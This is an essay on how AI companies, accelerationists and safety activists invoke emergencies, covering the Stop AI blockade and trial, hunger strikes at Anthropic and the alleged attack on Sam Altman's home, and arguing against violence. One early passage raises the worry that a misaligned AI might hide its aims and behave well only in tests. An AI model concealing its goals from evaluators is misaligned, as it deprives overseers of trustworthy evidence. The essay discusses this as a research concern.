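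The companies' argument is suspiciously flexible. A careful company has to catch up with a rival that is ahead and keep its lead over one that is behind. Evidence that AI is dangerous makes it more important that the right people build it, and evidence that AI is safe removes the reason not to. Amodei's views on a pause only partly fit this pattern. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple for safety researchers to learn much from them. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which removes that objection, but he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. But he did change his mind about slowing down, and he named the events that persuaded him.

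Some accelerationists have adopted a view that no warning could change. If companies say their models are safe, these accelerationists see no reason to slow down, and if companies say their models are dangerous, they dismiss this as hype or a plot to get rid of competitors. Bostrom's argument is much better because readers can put their own estimates into his model, and some estimates imply that nobody should ever launch.

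Safety advocates can fall into a similar habit when they treat bad behaviour by AI as proof of danger and good behaviour as a disguise. Häggström argues that a misaligned system might hide its aims, and says there is growing evidence that current models can detect something about their situation. This is a reasonable worry, and it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it looks. But advocates who discount good behaviour should say what other evidence would reassure them, such as results from a method that reads a model's aims directly and has already caught models known to be deceptive.

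### What would end the emergency?

Real emergencies end, and people who want to return to normal have usually thought about how to recognise when one is over. OpenAI gave an admirably clear example in its 2018 charter, promising that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has not used this clause, even though it and Anthropic now say that very powerful AI may be near. Each would presumably have to agree that the other was safety-conscious.

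More recent promises are vaguer. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would persuade it. Anthropic also removed the conditions under which it had to pause, which made it harder for outsiders to judge what would make it stop.

Bostrom gives numbers, but many other accelerationists don't. Their disagreement with the slowdown's supporters may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that both the opponents of the employees' petition and most of its signers want progress that is fast by historical standards. The signers are trying to prevent something much faster. If so, both sides could name a speed they would consider dangerous and compare their answers.

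Among safety advocates, Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate seriously with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. A government could apply this condition, although China's determination would be hard to judge. Häggström demands the consent of most of the world's people, which is also a real condition, but nobody has a way to hold such a vote.

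### Were cheaper options tried?

People who want an emergency to justify a conclusion tend to overlook lesser measures, because a measure that worked would remove the justification. Accelerationists who cite 170,000 deaths a day could check whether they are doing this. Many of those deaths come from diseases that doctors can already treat, and companies could develop AI for medicine without building a superintelligence that runs everything. Neither wider treatment nor medical AI would cure ageing, but anyone moved mainly by the deaths should be campaigning for both.

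Safety advocates who resign, sign petitions and lobby for laws are using the less drastic options. The test is harder to pass for those who want a complete and immediate halt, or who say that lawful methods have failed. The September calls for a slowdown came within days of one resignation, so it seems too early to say that persuasion doesn't work.

Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, applies much the same standard to the companies. He co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but he says he isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than a competitor. He is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. On that view, a company that says it cannot stop the race has to show how hard it has tried to stop it.

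Karpf doubts that voluntary measures are enough. He expects evaluators inside AI companies to be either underpaid and outmatched or hoping for jobs there. He notes that bank examiners have influence because the law places them inside banks. He wants regulators to use the powers they already have and to hold companies liable for harm. The companies could support this without giving up their lead, because the rules would apply to all of them.

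The safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests another option that would sacrifice little. One company would stop its frontier training, say publicly what it had stopped, and move the staff to safety research and products. If no other company followed, it would resume training. It would lose some of its lead, but everyone would learn whether the others were racing only because they expected it to race. Irving thinks this would be easier in one respect than a joint agreement, since the company could define the pause to suit its own teams.

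OpenAI stopped training for a time after the Hugging Face attack and remained one of the leading companies, so a company can evidently survive a short halt. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest step in the same direction. A longer pause that openly depended on how rivals responded would test the claim the companies have relied on since Altman's email, that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

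## The OpenAI blockade and the legal defence of necessity

The activist group Stop AI wants to end all development of AGI and superintelligence. Its members did not expect AI companies to stop voluntarily, and in 2024 they began to obstruct OpenAI physically. According to Stop AI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter blocked a road outside the company on 12 September and the entrance to one of its offices on 24 September and 21 October. They planned to tell a court that they were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

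The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. It closely resembles the argument from emergency, except that the person who broke the rule has to prove the premises to strangers.

### The chained door

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI put a chain and a large padlock on the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports that OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

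Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the protesters, had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years and became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, apparently to testify about the dangers of AI. A judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to reissue it if the court allowed the defence.

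In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the notion that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn could have spent a year in jail, but the court gave her 14 days, and she expected to serve about half of them. She began her sentence on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). She seems to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

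Public accounts of the trial do not make clear whether the judge let the jury consider necessity, or on what terms. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn had not persuaded the jury that her fear justified breaking the law. This suggests that the jurors heard some version of the argument, but a defendant can explain her reasons even when the judge has not told the jury that those reasons could be grounds for acquittal. The district attorney's announcement does not mention necessity. If the judge excluded the defence, the jury never decided whether AI had created an emergency, and the verdict is weak evidence of whether ordinary people think it has.

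### What a defendant has to prove

California's Court of Appeal explained the defence on 30 April 2026, about six weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction, in *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026), an opinion reproduced on animallaw.info. Hsiung had helped organise "open rescues", in which animal rights activists entered poultry farms without permission and removed birds they thought were suffering.

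The standard jury instruction on necessity requires defendants to show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided. They must also show that they actually believed the act was necessary, that a reasonable person would have believed so too, and that they did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury if the defendant lacks substantial evidence for any one of these six elements.

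Human extinction is a significant evil, but the court also requires imminence, as Walzer does. Defendants who have succeeded with this defence in California usually faced harm within hours or days. The court allowed it in 1974 for a prisoner who said she had escaped because other inmates were about to sexually assault her, and in 1998 for a homeless man who had slept in a park because he had nowhere else to sleep.

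The court held that Hsiung had faced no such emergency. He and his colleagues had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers, and they timed both rescues to coincide with an animal rights conference. Stop AI would have the same problem, since by February 2025 its members had been blocking OpenAI for five months. Even *AI 2027*, published about six weeks after the blockade, put superhuman AI two years away. The AI researcher David Krueger said at a Stop AI press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". The comparison describes the lack of consent quite well, but it also implies an immediate threat, and nobody thought that OpenAI could end the world on the weekend of the blockade.

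Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn also said that AI was already taking jobs, aiding surveillance and causing suicides. These harms don't depend on a forecast, but the court in Hsiung's case did not treat continuing harm as an emergency. Christopher Berry, a lawyer who supports Hsiung, objects that cruelty "does not stop being an emergency simply because it is ongoing". He has a point, since a person who is starving slowly still needs food. But locking an office door would have done little about any of the harms Kaufmyn listed.

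The lack of a legal alternative is nearly as hard to prove. The police had offered to let Kaufmyn protest legally on the sidewalk a few feet away, although that would have put less pressure on OpenAI. She could also have lobbied for a law. Connor Leahy, who briefs American lawmakers on AI for the campaign group ControlAI, said in the same broadcast that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these dangers and are often very concerned when they do. He said this 18 months after the blockade, so there was still much lawful persuasion left to try.

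Kaufmyn's side could answer that an alternative has to be adequate as well as legal. The court doubted Hsiung's claim partly because he had never filed a sworn complaint that would have required a magistrate to order a search of the farms. Nobody can file a similar complaint against a company for endangering humanity, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical about suing to stop AI before a disaster. If Congress ignored the danger for years while the courts refused to hear cases about it, this element of the defence would be much easier to meet.

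A blockade does better on the requirement not to create a greater danger. Chaining a door could trap someone in a fire, but that risk is tiny compared with extinction. Kaufmyn's belief also seems genuine, since she went to jail for acting on it and said beforehand that she was willing to accept the consequences.

Whether the belief was reasonable is more complicated, because the belief has two parts. The first is that AI might kill everyone, and her lawyers had good evidence for this part. Altman has said that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", and many AI researchers take the risk seriously. A jury might hesitate to call her fear unreasonable when the head of OpenAI has voiced it too. But judges can exclude such evidence. In Musk's separate civil suit against OpenAI, the judge refused to let an expert testify about extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony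 on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

The other part is that blocking the door was necessary to prevent extinction, and Altman's testimony could not have helped show that. Breaking into a cabin gets a freezing hiker out of the cold, but padlocking one door could not stop OpenAI from building AGI. Reichstadter defended the blockades partly by saying they had "gotten attention around the world", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. For that publicity to prevent extinction, it would have to win over voters, the voters would have to get Congress to pass an effective ban, and other countries would have to follow.

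If the blockade had a one-in-ten chance of making the difference at each of those four steps, its overall chance of success would be one in 10,000. Someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely could still calculate that the blockade saves 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.0001), which easily outweighs a trespass. But the necessity defence depends on whether a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary, not on whether it was a good bet. It therefore excludes most acts that have a high expected value but little chance of success.

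Kaufmyn would easily satisfy the last element, because she did not help to create the danger. An AI executive who says that the race forces the company to build dangerous systems is also making a necessity argument, but the company would find this element much harder to satisfy, because every leading company has helped to create that race.

### What happened to climate protesters

Courts have disagreed about similar claims from climate activists. On 11 October 2016, activists in four American states closed valves on pipelines that carried oil from Canada. In North Dakota the judge did not let Michael Foster argue necessity, and Foster went to prison. In Minnesota the judge allowed the defence for Annette Klapstein and Emily Johnston, but then acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved that they damaged the pipeline, so the jury never had to decide whether climate change justified their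 actions.

Washington's Supreme Court went further in 2021. George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. The court held that he could argue necessity to a jury because he had offered evidence that he had tried lawful methods without success. California's judges said in a footnote to Hsiung's case that they disagreed with this decision wherever it conflicted with their own law.

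Taylor had a stronger case than Kaufmyn in some ways. Climate change was already doing measurable damage, and campaigners had lobbied against fossil fuels for decades, whereas most of the public had heard little about extinction from AI before 2023. Closing a valve also stops some oil, at least for a few hours. In Kaufmyn's favour, the head of the company she opposed had publicly described the catastrophe she feared.

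A California court had taken a stricter view in 1985, when it refused the defence to people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant. It acknowledged the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad, but said that people could judge such acts necessary only "from a distance". Until then, lawbreakers had to "bear the short-term consequences of their actions". This seems hard on people who turn out to be right, but a jury has to decide within days and would be poorly suited to settling national policy on missiles or AI. Juries in different cities might also reach different verdicts on similar blockades.

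### Honest mistakes

The court rejected Hsiung's necessity argument but overturned two of his three convictions. A law professor and a former federal prosecutor had told him that necessity would make the rescues lawful. They were wrong, but the court ruled that he should have been allowed to tell the jury about their advice. For crimes that require a specific intent, such as trespassing to interfere with a business, an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked that intent. Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave stood because that crime does not require specific intent.

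The jury convicted Kaufmyn under the same section, which covers interfering with a business, so the ruling could matter to future AI protesters. They would need evidence of good faith, though, and few are likely to have a professor's legal opinion. The ruling also may not last, because both sides have asked the California Supreme Court to review it, as Roemer (2026) reports in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*. The attorney general's office complained that the ruling "makes a defendant's own moral code a defense".

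That complaint exaggerates the ruling, since jurors would still decide whether the defendant honestly believed the act was lawful. But the danger is real, because this defence works better the more thoroughly people have convinced themselves that an exception applies to them.

### How civil disobedience limits self-serving exceptions

Someone can break the law for good moral reasons and still be guilty. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious political act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or government policy. He thought such protesters show "fidelity to law" by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences, and that they try to persuade the majority that it is violating its own sense of justice. He also thought they should normally try legal means first.

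Martin Luther King had made a similar case in his 1963 "Letter from Birmingham Jail". He wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". His campaign began with gathering facts and negotiating. Volunteers then attended workshops where they asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back, and the organisers postponed their protests twice because of a local election. King took these steps even though he thought justice was long overdue and had no patience with people who told Black Americans to wait.

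These habits protect against the errors that make other exceptions dangerous. Because protesters act openly, other people can check their facts and argue with them, which FTX's customers had no chance to do. Accepting punishment means the lawbreaker bears some of the consequences, which discourages people who mainly want to benefit themselves. Non-violence limits the harm if the protesters are wrong. Nobody can reverse a killing, but OpenAI needed at most a bolt cutter and another day's work to recover from Kaufmyn's blockade.

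None of this shows that a protester is right, because fanatics also go willingly to jail, but it does leave the final decision with other people. A protester who blocks a door to draw attention to a danger is asking the public to act, while one who tries to shut a company down by force has already decided for them. Stop AI's members have blurred this distinction. Reichstadter praised the publicity, but he also claimed a right to take direct action "to stop an imminent threat to our lives", which sounds more like self-defence than persuasion.

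Khan (2026) reports in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that supporters have called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Parks broke the segregation rules she was protesting against, whereas Kaufmyn was not protesting against the law of trespass. Nobody can disobey a law that permits AI development, so AI protesters have to break some other law. This makes their message less clear and their actions easier to copy, since any group with a grievance can block a door.

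Protesters can ask a jury to acquit them and still accept punishment if they are convicted. King appealed against his conviction for marching in Birmingham and went back to jail when he lost. Kaufmyn used the legal defences she had and then served her sentence. Protesters who argue necessity also let a jury decide whether their case justifies an exception to the law, which is better than deciding that alone.

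### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic

Some activists have gone on hunger strike, which breaks no law and mainly harms themselves. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

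Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike at Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November 2026. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police had arrested demonstrators there four days earlier, the day Anthropic went public. Callender wants Anthropic to stop using AI to build better AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he has also asked the company to stop developing AI altogether and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

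Anthropic is very unlikely to agree to either, but Callender has offered easier terms. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would stop if the company met any one of them. He has also demanded a warning that AI might kill everyone. Amodei has already said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so a warning of some kind would be a smaller concession for Anthropic than a halt.

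A hunger strike avoids most objections to emergency exceptions because the person who makes the judgement also suffers for it, but it still puts pressure on others. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for 40 days or more, and that he planned to target OpenAI next. A company that changed its policy to save a striker's life would be responding to how much he was willing to suffer, which has little to do with whether he was right, and opponents of a pause could use the same tactic.

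Short timelines also affect how strikers value their own lives. One striker, who was on the tenth day of his strike on 2 December, was 22. If he expected the world to end in three years, he may have thought he was risking only three years of life, when he may have been risking sixty.

### The charge that believers do not mean it

Most people who say that AI may soon kill everyone have done nothing like this. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their willingness to take drastic measures. Sceptics sometimes argue that if the advocates really expected extinction within a few years, they would do far more than write essays and attend conferences, so they must not believe what they say. Some activists use the same argument to recruit people for blockades.

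This argument assumes that anyone who believes in a terrible danger must also believe that drastic action would reduce it. A person who thinks extinction is 50% likely has good reason to avoid an act that would make it 51% likely, for example by discrediting people trying to persuade Congress. Higher stakes make such mistakes worse. Advocates may also think that some acts are wrong even in an emergency, and a moral constraint would restrain people very little if it lapsed whenever they were frightened.

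People also respond to real dangers less dramatically than the argument requires. During the Cold War, many people thought a nuclear war was likely and still went to work and saved for retirement. Suppose 2% of sincere believers do something drastic, compared with 0.1% of people who are pretending. An observer who is 50% confident that an advocate is sincere should then lower that confidence only to about 49.5% after learning that the advocate has done nothing drastic. Even if every advocate were a hypocrite, the evidence about AI would be the same.

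The charge is fairer when it concerns easy, lawful acts. Someone who claims to expect extinction by 2030 but has never written to a legislator, given money or changed jobs should probably explain why. So should a researcher who gives the same estimate while making AI more powerful, though Alexander's argument for staying inside the companies is one possible explanation. Others have given up well-paid jobs because of their beliefs.

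Taking bigger risks to prove one's sincerity will never satisfy this kind of critic, who can always name something more extreme. Stop AI has publicly committed to non-violence, and Kaufmyn has kept to it. But Kirchner, a co-founder of the group, vanished in late 2025 after the police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. When Kaufmyn's trial began, she turned to a livestream camera and asked him to get in touch.

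## Violence and threats against AI companies

Sam Kirchner, who had blocked OpenAI's entrances with other members of Stop AI, vanished in November 2025. Five months later, someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary device. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who had written about human extinction, and he has pleaded not guilty. Nearly everything publicly known about either man's conduct comes from colleagues, police or prosecutors.

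### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as their new leader on 28 October 2025. Hall wanted to offer the public more hope than Kirchner did, and later thought this disagreement had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". According to City Journal, Stop AI said three weeks after the election that Kirchner had assaulted another member for refusing to let him buy a weapon with the group's money. Kirchner had also made violent statements, and colleagues feared he would use the weapon against AI company employees. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* names Hall as the member Kirchner allegedly attacked.

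Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes Stop AI's account of what its members did next. They kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police they were worried about AI developers' safety, and expelled him. When they met him later that day, he agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. They did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. On the morning of 21 November, they found his home unlocked and empty, and they warned security staff at the major American AI companies.

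OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes an internal message saying that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Police had also answered an emergency call about a man making threats near one of the offices, but nobody has shown publicly that the man was Kirchner, and Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The evidence shows that Kirchner's colleagues had become afraid of what he might do, but not that he attacked or threatened anyone at OpenAI.

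Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area for Kirchner, worried that he would hurt someone else or himself. Kirchner's friends apparently still hadn't heard from him in 2026, when Kaufmyn made her appeal on the livestream.

His disappearance also hurt the lawful side of the campaign. Stop AI's members told SFGATE that the court cancelled the subpoena for Altman because Kirchner missed the hearing about it. Hall said the group had been "making progress."

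### The charges against Moreno-Gama

The attack on Altman's home on 10 April 2026 injured nobody. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill Altman, attacked the house, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened people there. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

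He also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

Police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. Maxwell (2026) reported in June, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, that police thought she might have been a co-conspirator, though requesting a late checkout is weak evidence of a plot. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). At such a hearing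 a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, not whether the defendant is guilty.

### Which premises did they examine?

*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that court documents quote Moreno-Gama's writing about "our impending extinction". Press reports also attribute to him a message saying it was "close to midnight". If these words are his, he believed the stakes were extreme and the danger was near.

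He seems to have thought much less about whether violence would reduce the danger. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that urged others to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors. That implies he had some idea that frightened executives would stop building AI, but nothing prosecutors have quoted explains why other executives and investors would not replace them. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself, which reads more like a hope of converting Altman than a plan to change the industry.

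According to the criminal complaint, he also wrote that he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". He appears to have accepted the sceptics' argument that sincere believers would do something drastic. Even if an attack proves that the attacker is sincere, it does not make AI safer.

There is also little sign that he had run out of lawful options. About two years earlier, he had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him about it. Ward told the Associated Press (2026) that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures". Both accounts could be true if most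 of his advocacy was online, but occasional posts over two years are a small part of what a citizen can lawfully do.

Kirchner had spent over a year blockading OpenAI and preparing for trial, so he had more reason to feel that peaceful methods were slow. But he disappeared while his group still hoped to question Altman under oath, probably its best opportunity yet.

### Mental illness and high-pressure groups

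Ward says that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and is now receiving treatment. At the July hearing, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of being prosecuted, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage. Ward also said that Moreno-Gama is autistic, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*. The claim of psychosis is more relevant, because autism does not explain an attempt to kill someone.

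Defence lawyers have an obvious reason to emphasise illness, and prosecutors to emphasise planning, but illness doesn't rule out planning. A psychotic person can plan a journey and write a coherent document. If Ward is right, though, the case is weak evidence of what most people will do when they come to expect extinction from AI. It is more relevant to the premise that people can judge for themselves whether they face an emergency, because someone in a psychotic crisis will struggle to notice that their judgement has failed and depends on others to notice it.

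Kirchner's colleagues refused him the money, reported him and warned the people he might hurt, even though he had helped found their group and they shared his fear. Their refusal was the kind of independent check that Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues at FTX failed to provide.

Some groups make such a refusal less likely. Ozy Brennan examined several in "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", a 2025 article for the magazine Asterisk. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and interviewed people who had been in its most troubled groups. The worst case was the Zizians, a small circle that American authorities have linked to six deaths, though its violence was not aimed at AI companies.

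Brennan thinks the essays seemed to promise that anyone who learned to think well could join the few people shaping humanity's future. This attracted some people who badly wanted to matter and would follow a leader who offered them the chance. The groups that went wrong tended to cut members off from outsiders and spend enormous amounts of time analysing one another's minds. Belief in a coming AI catastrophe raised the pressure, because a quarrel or a personal failing could seem to affect the fate of the world. Groups with practical work did better, since their members could see from ordinary results when they were wrong.

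Interviews with former members cannot show how common such groups are, and most people who worry about AI have never belonged to one. Moreno-Gama's alleged path to violence was also different, since the organisations he approached kept him at a distance. But Brennan's account suggests that keeping friends and a job outside the cause is a simple precaution, because someone who does not share its assumptions can then hear a new plan before anyone acts on it.

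### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Yudkowsky (2026) responded to the attack at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that, contrary to what critics often suggest, he needn't favour violence even if he is right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because no individual attack could remove the danger.

His main argument is that other people or companies would replace any that stopped. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else. If Google closed it, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips. OpenAI's history supports him. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and he was back within five days.

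Yudkowsky also contrasts AI with problems in which partial success helps. Preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air. Stopping 5% of AI research, he argues, would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. It would not even give people 5% more time, because the speed of progress is not proportional to the number of researchers.

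This somewhat understates the value of delay, because an extra year could give governments time to agree on a treaty. But an attack on one person would cause very little delay, and it could make the treaty less likely. If a lawful campaign has a 10% chance of preventing extinction, an attack that discredits it and lowers that chance to 9.9% causes eight million deaths in expectation.

AI executives also say that somebody else would do the work if they stopped. Yudkowsky accepts that this is largely true of individual researchers, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". It can therefore be a reason against violence even if it doesn't justify taking the job.

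He wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for advanced AI in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits that this involves force, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they cannot, and he wants Altman to face only the first kind. A taxpayer who pays on time need not fear the police, but has no way of knowing how to avoid an unknown number of private attackers.

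The distinction is useful, but the most extreme part of his proposal fits it poorly. If North Korea built an unsupervised data centre and ignored every warning, he would want other countries to destroy it with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. A treaty does not normally bind countries that refuse to sign it, and international law mostly limits the use of force to self-defence and action authorised by the UN Security Council. The people near that data centre would also have no say. Governments considering such a strike would have to establish the same premises as anyone else who claims an emergency, though they would at least have to do so in front of other governments and after a public warning.

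### Is it enough to say that violence fails?

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long on whether violence works. A few asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it could stop AI. He replied that he had not said so and pointed to his 2008 essay on human error. Others who worry about AI said that trying to murder Altman was evil, for the same reasons murder usually is. But they doubted that saying so would persuade someone already considering it.

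The argument that violence would fail depends on facts that can change, and a determined reader may respond by looking for a plan that would succeed. A moral constraint against killing applies whether or not a plan would work. But someone who has already decided that ordinary morality is suspended may listen only to the argument from failure. Yudkowsky was writing partly for "impressionable young people", so he had a reason to stress that argument, though a speaker can make both. PauseAI put the moral argument first, saying that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI also condemned the attack and that both groups said Moreno-Gama had never been a member.

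Another reader objected that states are not the only source of legitimate force. The reader argued that Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking the norms he was supposed to uphold, and that people with no lawful recourse may sometimes defend themselves. Many people would accept this argument about a tyranny, but it doesn't fit the United States in 2026, where opponents of AI companies could protest, sue and vote, and where members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence five months after the attack.

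### Evidence on whether violence helps a cause

Yudkowsky says that statistics favour non-violent movements, especially in countries with functioning police. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow governments, end occupations or secede. About 53% of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But people may choose violence when their position is already desperate, which would lower the success rate of violent campaigns even if violence didn't reduce their chances.

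Terrorism is a closer comparison. In 2006 Max Abrahms found that 28 groups that the American government had listed as terrorist organisations had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Many of those goals, such as destroying a state, would have been hard to achieve by any method.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide at random who reads about which tactics. Orazani and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Participants read news stories about real or invented protests and then rated their support for the cause. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

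| Tactics in the story | Effect on support | How the average reader compares with people in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent | +0.25 | More supportive than about 60% of them |
| Violent | −0.04 (95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12) | More supportive than about 48% of them |

In these experiments, non-violent protest gained modest support, and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimated effect of violence was close to zero, with an interval that includes both a small loss and a small gain. The results suggest that a movement that turns to violence gives up the support peaceful protest would have won, but they do not show that violence drives people away.

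Reading an article is also very different from living through a campaign of attacks. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that successful violent groups frighten people into not calling them violent, an effect laboratory experiments would miss, and that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. However, in 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in experiments that a faction using radical tactics, such as destroying property, could increase support for moderates in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

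That finding does little to support an attacker's case. It comes from online experiments that asked people about movements with separate factions, and in the AI case critics immediately tried to tie the moderates to the attack. None of this research measures whether attempting to kill an executive changes AI policy. Primoratz requires strong reasons to believe that violence will work, and this research does not provide them.

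### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

After Kirchner disappeared, Techdirt described his case as a wake-up call about "doomer rhetoric". City Journal connected it to Silicon Valley's long-standing fears about AI and cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of alarm about the technology. After the attack on Altman, some people went further and called criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by an unknown listener more likely without urging it.

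The critics are right that ideas can influence whom a troubled person attacks. Someone in a mental health crisis who had never heard of AI risk would be unlikely to travel to Altman's house. It is harder to show that the warnings make violence more common overall. If 20 million people hear them, and one in ten million would turn to political violence in a given year whatever they had heard, that audience would include two attackers that year. To blame the warnings for more than the choice of target, a critic would have to show that people who heard them became violent more often than similar people who did not.

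The argument that describing the danger of AI amounts to incitement would also apply to the companies. Altman and Amodei have both warned of catastrophe, and they have reached larger audiences than Stop AI.

Yudkowsky mainly replies that a belief does not become false because someone could use it to justify violence. If superintelligence really might kill everyone, people have to be able to say so, or governments will never act. He refuses to let speech about important matters be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". Otherwise a single attacker could end a public debate, even if the attacker wanted the other side to win. He accuses some accelerationists of taunting AI's critics for not being violent, and tells young readers to notice that when people goad their opponents into doing something, it is because the people goading expect to benefit.

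He accepts that society has a reason to penalise movements that gain from violence, since leaders could otherwise send out attackers and then disown them. But if the penalty is too heavy, opponents gain from provoking an attack. He thinks leaders owe the public a sincere effort to restrain their followers but can't be expected to succeed every time.

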